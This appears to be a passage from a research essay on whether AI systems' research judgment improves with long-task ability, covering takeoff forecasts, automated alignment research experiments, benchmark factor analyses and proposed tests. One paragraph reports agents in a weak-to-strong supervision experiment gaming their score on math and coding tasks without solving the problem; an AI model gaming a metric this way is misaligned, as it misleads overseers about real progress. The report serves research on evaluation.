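The date in the top row is close to the February date from the selected simulations. Starting with worse taste causes a much longer delay if taste improves slowly. If AI systems were two standard deviations below the median researcher in September, the date in the top row would be four months later and the date in the bottom row two years later.

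Slower improvement also weakens the feedback from better taste to faster research. In the December 2025 model, if taste were the only thing improving, the time needed for each doubling of research speed would change by a factor of

2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) ≈ 1.21

The 0.315 is how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and the 0.248 is the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. At these median values, each doubling takes about 20% longer than the one before. If taste improved half as fast, each doubling would take 2.9 times as long as the last. If it improved a third faster than in the model, each doubling would be slightly shorter than the last. Doublings got shorter in 38% of AI Futures Project's simulations, so modest changes in this rate determine whether better taste alone can keep accelerating research.

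Judgment could also lag in only some decisions. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, adapted the November forecast by dividing taste into two skills. One is finding small-scale results that will hold up in a large training run, which agents can learn from repeated tests. The other is telling whether a measured improvement has real value. The first still improves by three standard deviations a year at the 2025 pace, but the second improves by only 0.5. This delays the arrival of AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks from June 2027 to February 2029. The 0.5 is an assumption, but the division resembles the one between choosing experiments within a project and choosing the project.

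### Can many attempts replace judgment?

These delays assume that research needs good judgment. A laboratory with cheap agents could instead try nearly every idea. If each idea independently works with probability p, the chance that at least one of n ideas works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a good researcher's ideas work 20% of the time and an agent's work 5% of the time. For a 90% chance that at least one idea works, the researcher must test 11 ideas and the agent must test 45. If each test costs $20, the agent's poorer judgment costs an extra $680. If each test occupies a large cluster for three months, hardly any laboratory could afford the 34 extra tests.

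The laboratory also has to recognize which ideas worked. Suppose every good idea passes its test, but so does one bad idea in 20. Out of 100 ideas from the researcher, 20 good ones and 4 bad ones pass. Out of 100 from the agent, 5 good ones and about 5 bad ones pass, so about half of the agent's apparent successes are false. Many attempts can make up for poor judgment only when tests use few resources and are very reliable.

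Anthropic's experiment with automated alignment researchers came close to meeting these conditions. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's labels. People may face a similar problem when they supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

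PGR = (score achieved − weak model's score) / (score with correct labels − weak model's score)

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days. They used 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000 in total.

People had chosen the problem, the score, the data and the models, and had helped choose the approaches. The agents improved much faster and finished with a higher score when each started with a different research direction. Without assigned directions, they soon concentrated on a few ideas, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own labels. But the agents also succeeded in many directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail, so testing an idea, at $22 an hour, was a better guide than the researchers' predictions.

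The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On math questions, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct. On coding questions, they worked out which model had written each solution and which models tended to be right. Wen and colleagues therefore used a third dataset, of chat preferences, for the main experiment. The agents' best method also worked on math and coding, while another worked on math but not on coding.

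In an August 2026 Anthropic study that covered more alignment problems, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents reduce ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is good evidence that agents can find ways to fix a known failure. But someone had already identified each failure and worked out how to measure it, which is often a large part of alignment research.

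OpenAI made many attempts on a much larger scale in mathematics, giving an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Mowshowitz's October 2026 post *New Math from OpenAI*. That month, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by the model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*.

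| Research | Source of the problems | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong supervision | Anthropic's researchers | PGR on held-out data | 0.97, compared with 0.23 for people |
| Ten alignment failures | Known failures | Measured reduction in each failure | Best methods beat ideas from 28 researchers |
| Mathematics at OpenAI | About 4,000 supplied problems | Proofs, some with computer-checkable code | Solutions or progress on 372 |

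The model made progress on about 9% of the problems, and nobody had to predict which ones. A mathematician who can spend a year on only one problem needs to judge which ones are likely to be solvable. OpenAI could skip that judgment because each attempt used few resources. However, somebody had already judged the listed problems worth solving, and the model's attempts did not replace that judgment.

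Checking was also easier than in most research. The Xena Project reported in November, in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. OpenAI withdrew three papers the day after posting them because of a sign error. No similar check exists for whether a proposed alignment project addresses a real danger.

Running many short attempts can more fully replace deciding when to abandon one. If a laboratory runs 45 short tests at once, it loses little when most of them run longer than they should. It would lose far more with three-month projects, and it might not have a reliable score for choosing which to continue.

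### What would alignment research gain?

If the one-skill view is right, a company could let agents choose which alignment problems to work on at about the same time as it lets them do the work. People would still need a way to decide whether to trust the agents' choices, especially when the consequences appear only years later.

If the separate-signal view is right, people will have to direct capable agents for a time, and automation will help least with alignment problems that are hard to score. Anthropic's examples of such problems are forecasting the risks of future AI systems and detecting deception, which requires correctly attributing beliefs and intentions to a model. On TASTE, models' preferences among safety proposals also matched those of experienced researchers poorly, so people could not yet leave the choice to models.

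If agents' judgment lags, people could supply the direction. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, assigning each agent a direction took little human time and helped a great deal. They want agents to take over well-specified problems so that researchers have more time for the vaguer, riskier ones that most need human judgment. They expect designing evaluations to become the main bottleneck, since agents need a measure they can optimize without exploiting its flaws.

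How well this works depends on how much of the research still needs people. If that share is h, and agents do everything else s times faster, the overall speedup is

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

| Share that needs people | Agents 10 times faster | Agents 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |

If capabilities research needs people for a tenth of the work and hard-to-score alignment research needs them for half (both shares are invented), the same agents help capabilities research much more. The difference grows as agents improve. A company could reduce the problem by moving people from coding to alignment, but they would need good judgment about alignment, which takes years to learn.

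Anthropic's figures give some idea of how much work is still done at human speed. Its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) infers that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output, if the code is as good as before. He cautions that coding is only part of research, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with the analysis.

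Cotra estimates a larger speedup from METR's assessment. Training compute also contributes to progress, so doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve two to three times faster. That improvement depends on labor and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. Because ideas keep getting harder to find, Cotra guesses that the present figure is about ten times, though she is very uncertain. This is close to the 12 times reported by Anthropic's staff.

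If researchers work ten times faster, at most a tenth of their original work can still take as long as it did, so either directing research takes little time or AI already speeds that up too. With a fourfold speedup, the limit is a quarter. These limits apply to Anthropic's research as a whole, and the share of work that still takes as long as before is probably larger for alignment problems without a clear score.

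A lag in judgment would also give people more time, about two and a half extra years at the slowest rate in the earlier calculation. Alignment researchers could spend those years directing capable agents and trying to turn more of their own problems into ones that agents can score. Wen and colleagues argue that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would help with problems that have no clear score, because people could then train models on work they can judge only imperfectly. The agents' methods have not yet provided such a solution. When the team tried one of the leading methods with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise.

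## What evidence would decide the question?

Most of the evidence so far comes from finished models, and outsiders rarely know what developers trained them on. To decide between the two views, researchers need observations that the views predict differently:

| Observation | One-skill view predicts | Separate-signal view predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment scores of models with equal time horizons | Roughly equal, apart from noise | Quite different, with the same models ahead on several judgment tests |
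| Choice of projects after training only on long checkable tasks | Improves along with the time horizon | Hardly improves |
| Decisions to abandon problems that have no solution, after the same training | Improve too | Improve much less than decisions within solvable tasks |
| Benefit that agents get from an expert's choice of direction | Shrinks as time horizons grow | Persists until developers train on judgment |
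| Results of projects that models choose, compared with those researchers choose | The gap closes as time horizons grow | The gap closes only after training on such choices |

Models are currently worse than experts at research judgment, and newer models are mostly better than older ones. The table omits these findings because they are consistent with both views.

### How many comparisons does a judgment test need?

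Judgment tests have been too small to settle much. When a model chooses between two proposals n times, the standard error of its score near 50% is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

For TASTE's 92 pairs of safety proposals, this is about 5.2 percentage points. A model that guessed every time would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of cases, so Fable 5's 60% barely differs from guessing. For a margin of plus or minus 5 points, a test needs

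n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 384 pairs

Comparing two models takes more pairs. If their mistakes are unrelated, the difference between their scores still has a margin of error of about 7 points with 384 pairs.

These figures assume that every pair is independent, but Baig and colleagues built their 92 pairs from only 50 proposals, so an odd judgment about one proposal can affect up to ten pairs. If this overlap halves the useful information, the standard error rises to about 7.4 points and the larger test needs 768 pairs. TASTE took about 90 hours of researchers' time, or roughly an hour for each pair kept after filtering. At that rate, 384 pairs would take about 375 hours and 768 pairs about 750. A large AI company could fund that work, but few experienced safety researchers have the time to do it.

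### Compare models with equal time horizons

Across models released over several years, almost any two abilities will appear closely linked, even if developers trained each one separately.

The measures may also share errors. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, notes that Epoch AI's capabilities index and METR's time horizon both began rising faster in 2024, when the best models were moving on to harder tests with more steps. If those tests show larger gaps between similar models than older tests did, steady progress would look like acceleration on both measures.

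Researchers can remove the common trend by fitting the scores on each judgment test k to time horizon:

Jₘₖ = aₖ + bₖ log₂ Hₘ + eₘₖ

Here J is model m's score on the test, H is its time horizon, and e is the remainder, the part of the score that time horizon doesn't explain. Researchers would then check whether the remainders agree across tests. If models that choose safety proposals better than their horizons predict also choose experiments better than predicted, both tests measure something that time horizon doesn't. The separate-signal view predicts such agreement, and the one-skill view predicts very little. Adding release date to the equation would limit the comparison to models of similar age.

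Small tests could easily hide this agreement. Suppose that, among models with equal horizons, true judgment scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and a correlation of 0.5 between two tests. With 92 pairs in each test, noise would reduce the observed correlation to about 0.24, and researchers would need about 134 models to detect it reliably. With 384 pairs, the observed correlation would be about 0.40, and 47 models would be enough. Researchers would also have to measure each model's time horizon. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would alone take 3,200 hours of skilled work.

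Researchers have already used factor analysis to look for shared differences among other kinds of benchmark. This method infers a few hidden quantities, called factors, from which scores tend to rise and fall together. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) both report a single dominant factor in widely used benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) also examines how far such a factor merely follows release date, and whether benchmarks that imitate paid professional work measure something distinct. *AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) studies creative work, from brainstorming and humor to science.

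| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | Five benchmarks | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | Ten benchmarks | 75% |
| Zhu | 96, counting different settings of one model separately | Twelve benchmarks | 74.5%, or 59.6% after adjusting for release date |
| Beaty and colleagues | 83 | Six areas of creative work | 81.5% |

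The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because Zhu counted only variation that the benchmarks share. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the largest factor. The fall to 59.6% could still be chance, since the 95% interval runs from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33 points. The professional-work benchmarks didn't form a separate factor, which is consistent with one general ability.

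Factor analysis can easily miss a modest separate ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes an earlier study that found three factors among 29 models, but with a statistical fit below the usual standard. Zhu's method would have detected a second factor only if that factor had been about 70% larger than it was in the data.

Zhu therefore also tried to predict each professional-work benchmark from the other benchmarks. Three factors together predicted slightly better than a simple average, which already explained 77% of the variation. The advantage disappeared with a different family of statistical methods, though those methods were less accurate overall. Researchers could run a similar check for research judgment by predicting a model's score on one judgment test from its time horizon alone, then adding its score on another judgment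 test to see whether the prediction improves.

None of these analyses includes research judgment, and creativity is probably the closest substitute. Beaty and colleagues found that models' creativity scores correlated at 0.55 with a test of abstract reasoning, and that a single creativity factor remained after they removed the reasoning scores. Models with higher creativity scores also agreed more with people's ratings of creative work, with a correlation of 0.34 even after accounting for reasoning and knowledge. So producing creative work and judging it seem to share something that general ability doesn't fully explain. If the separate-signal view is right, research judgment should show the same pattern.

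Evidence on judging arguments favors the one-skill view. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) contains 951 expert-rated critiques of arguments about subjects such as AI safety, decision theory and ethics. Models' scores closely followed their general capabilities, although the comparison covered only a few models. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) have since combined three benchmarks of this kind into an index that could serve as one of the judgment tests.

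Remainders can agree across tests even if there is only one skill. If a model's horizon is measured too low, its general ability will lead it to score higher than predicted on every judgment test. This is a serious problem because METR's interval for a single model can span more than three and a half doublings. Beaty and colleagues' result has the same weakness, because a single reasoning test is an imperfect measure of general reasoning.

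Companies' habits could have a similar effect. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) mention a second component of benchmark scores called "Claudiness". It describes a pattern common in Anthropic's Claude models, which is strong coding but poor vision and math. Adding a few coding tests to the analysis would help detect this. If coding scores have the same remainders as judgment scores, those remainders probably don't reflect judgment.

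The prompt also affects how models compare. When Baig and colleagues added examples of researchers' preferences to their scoring guide, Kimi K3's score rose from 59% to 66%, while Claude Opus 5's fell from 51% to 41%. Researchers should therefore try several prompts for every model and choose one before they see the final scores. They should also keep the test private, because a model trained on the expert ratings would appear to have good judgment.

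### Train two copies of one model

Comparing finished models can't show what caused their differences. A developer could find out by training one copy of a model on long checkable tasks and another on judgment labels, such as experts' preferences or the results of past projects, then measuring time horizon and judgment in both copies and the original. If the copy trained on long tasks was also much better than the original at choosing projects, that would strongly support the one-skill view. If only the copy trained on judgment labels improved at choosing projects, the separate-signal view would be right, at least for that model and those tasks.

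Yin and colleagues did a small version of this with math and conversation. They also varied the training questions separately from the reward, to find out which of them mattered:

| Training questions | Reward | Math test | Open-ended conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Checked answers | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Math | Reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% |
| Many subjects | Checked answers | 77.6% | 35.1% |
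| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6% | 47.8% |
| Conversation | Reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% |

Math scores were almost the same in every case. Conversation improved most when the questions were open-ended and the reward covered the whole response. Changing only the reward on math questions helped very little. If research judgment works the same way, paying experts to grade an agent's long coding runs would teach it little judgment unless the tasks also left the agent real choices to make.

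Transfer was also much stronger in one direction. Training on conversation raised the score on a coding benchmark from 58.5% to 82.3%, about as much as training on checked math did. Training on research judgment might likewise lengthen time horizons more than training on long tasks improves judgment. The two abilities would then be closely related, as the one-skill view holds, but developers would still need a separate training signal for judgment.

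The order of training mattered too. When Yin and colleagues further trained the conversation-trained model on checked math, its conversation score fell from 61.2% to 52.2%. A developer that finishes with a large amount of training on checkable tasks could therefore weaken judgment it had already taught the model.

Each of these runs took only 20 to 27 GPU-hours, and the main result held for a model twice as large. Training on long tasks would cost far more. If a developer used 5,000 tasks, with eight two-hour attempts at each, the training would take 80,000 agent-hours, or about $1.8 million at the $22 an hour that Anthropic's automated alignment researchers cost. The developer would also have to repeat the training several times, because identical runs can give different results. A much smaller model would be cheaper, but it might be too weak to learn from long tasks at all.

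Training on judgment labels could look more effective than it is if the original model is poorly prompted. On TASTE, Fable 5 scored 46% with plain instructions and 60% with the researchers' scoring guide, with no further training. Beaty and colleagues found that telling models to "be creative" improved their creative work about four times as much as turning on reasoning did, although they tested the two changes on different sets of models. The trained model should therefore be compared with the original model using the best prompt anyone can find.

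The training labels and the final test should come from different experts, or the model may simply learn one group's preferences. Using different experts would not help if the whole field shared the same mistaken preferences. The original model may also have been trained on research judgment, and later training on long tasks could bring that judgment out. The result would then look like transfer from long tasks, even though the judgment came from separate training. Only the developer is likely to know enough about the model's earlier training to rule this out.

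### Give some agents an expert's direction

A company deciding how much research to hand over to AI agents may care less about where judgment comes from than about whether the agents still need human direction. To measure that, researchers could give some agents only a project's goal and give others the same goal plus an expert's choice of direction. Repeating this with models of different time horizons would show whether the expert's help becomes less valuable as horizons grow.

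No published study seems to have done this across several models. The closest is the weak-to-strong experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in which agents did better when each started from a different assigned direction. But those agents all ran the same model, and some of the benefit came from spreading them over more ideas, which random directions might also have achieved. A third group of agents with random directions would separate the value of variety from the value of the expert's judgment.

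The ten alignment failures in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* would suit this test, because public benchmarks already measure them and agents propose their own methods. Researchers could use the list of more than 60 tasks in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) to decide which choices the expert should make. Epoch AI divided the work that needs taste more finely than other work, because people disagree about it most. One of its examples is deciding whether to scale up a particular training method.

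Decisions to abandon an approach need a separate version of the test. The expert would check the agent's progress at fixed times and could order it to switch, while other agents would decide for themselves. Some projects should have no solution, so that an agent can't do well simply by persisting.

Ten projects, four models and three groups of agents make 120 experiments. If each cost as much as the weak-to-strong experiment, about $18,000, the total would be roughly $2.2 million. Shorter projects would cost less, but experts' choices might also matter less in them.

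The result could depend on how researchers measure the benefit of expert direction. Suppose an expert's direction raises a weak agent's score from 10 to 15 and a strong agent's from 40 to 50. The benefit has doubled in points, from 5 to 10, but halved as a percentage, from 50% to 25%. One researcher could report that direction matters more as models improve, and another that it matters less. Lewis argues that this problem affects every measure of AI ability, because nobody knows whether equal steps on a scale are equal improvements.

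Time is probably a better measure than the difference in scores. Researchers could report how many hours an undirected agent needs to match what an agent directed by an expert achieves in ten. If that number falls from 30 to 12 as agents become able to do longer tasks, the expert is becoming less useful. Measuring time also helps when both groups score near the maximum, because the difference in scores would then shrink even if the agents' judgment had not improved.

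The expert may also be wrong. The researchers in the weak-to-strong experiment were wrong about many directions. If an expert's bad advice cancels out the good, the advice will seem to have no value, and the agents will seem to have good judgment. Several experts should therefore choose directions for each project independently. The projects should also be new, because an agent that has read the published solution doesn't need an expert to point it out.

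### Run every project

The most direct test is to have models and researchers choose among the same projects, then carry out all of the projects and compare the results. A model could then get credit for disagreeing with experts when it was right. Running the rejected projects is essential, because otherwise nobody would know whether one of them was better.

Kanke's rTaste came close, but it had no human choices for comparison, and models judged which results were valuable. Baig and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Si, Hashimoto and Yang that compared how research ideas from models and from people turned out in practice. It tested who has better ideas rather than who can recognize the best idea on a shared list.

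The main obstacle is the number of projects needed. Suppose each list contains five projects, models pick the best one 38% of the time, as Kanke's agents did, and researchers pick it 50% of the time. If their successes are independent, detecting this difference reliably takes about 270 lists, or 1,350 projects. With Kanke's limit of 45 minutes on one GPU, the projects would take about 1,000 GPU-hours, which is cheap. If each project took three months, they would take nearly 340 years of work.

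A laboratory could run this test today with small experiments, but good choices matter least there because the laboratory can try every option. A model that chooses well among 45-minute experiments may also not choose well among three-month projects. A sensible compromise is to repeat the test with projects of an hour, a day and a week, and see whether models fall further behind researchers as the projects get longer. If the separate-signal view is right, they will, because longer projects give developers less feedback to train on.

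Using past projects would avoid most of the cost, but their results may be in a model's training data. One check is to give the model only a project's title, ask what the project found, and compare the answer with that of a model whose training ended before the project was published. If the first model gets much more right, its choice is weak evidence of its judgment. Unpublished projects are safer, provided that nobody has described them online.

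Weak prompting can also put a model at a disadvantage, because researchers who know a field bring years of background to choosing a project, while a model may see only a page of text. Both should have the same documents and enough time to investigate. A good project can also look bad if the agent carrying it out makes a mistake in the code. Attempting a sample of the failed projects a second time would show how often this happens.

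Even with perfect results, the value of each finding would be a matter of opinion. Experts could rate the finished work without knowing who chose the project. This is easier than rating proposals because they don't have to guess whether the idea will work. But they could all be wrong about what matters, and for some alignment research nobody would find out for years.
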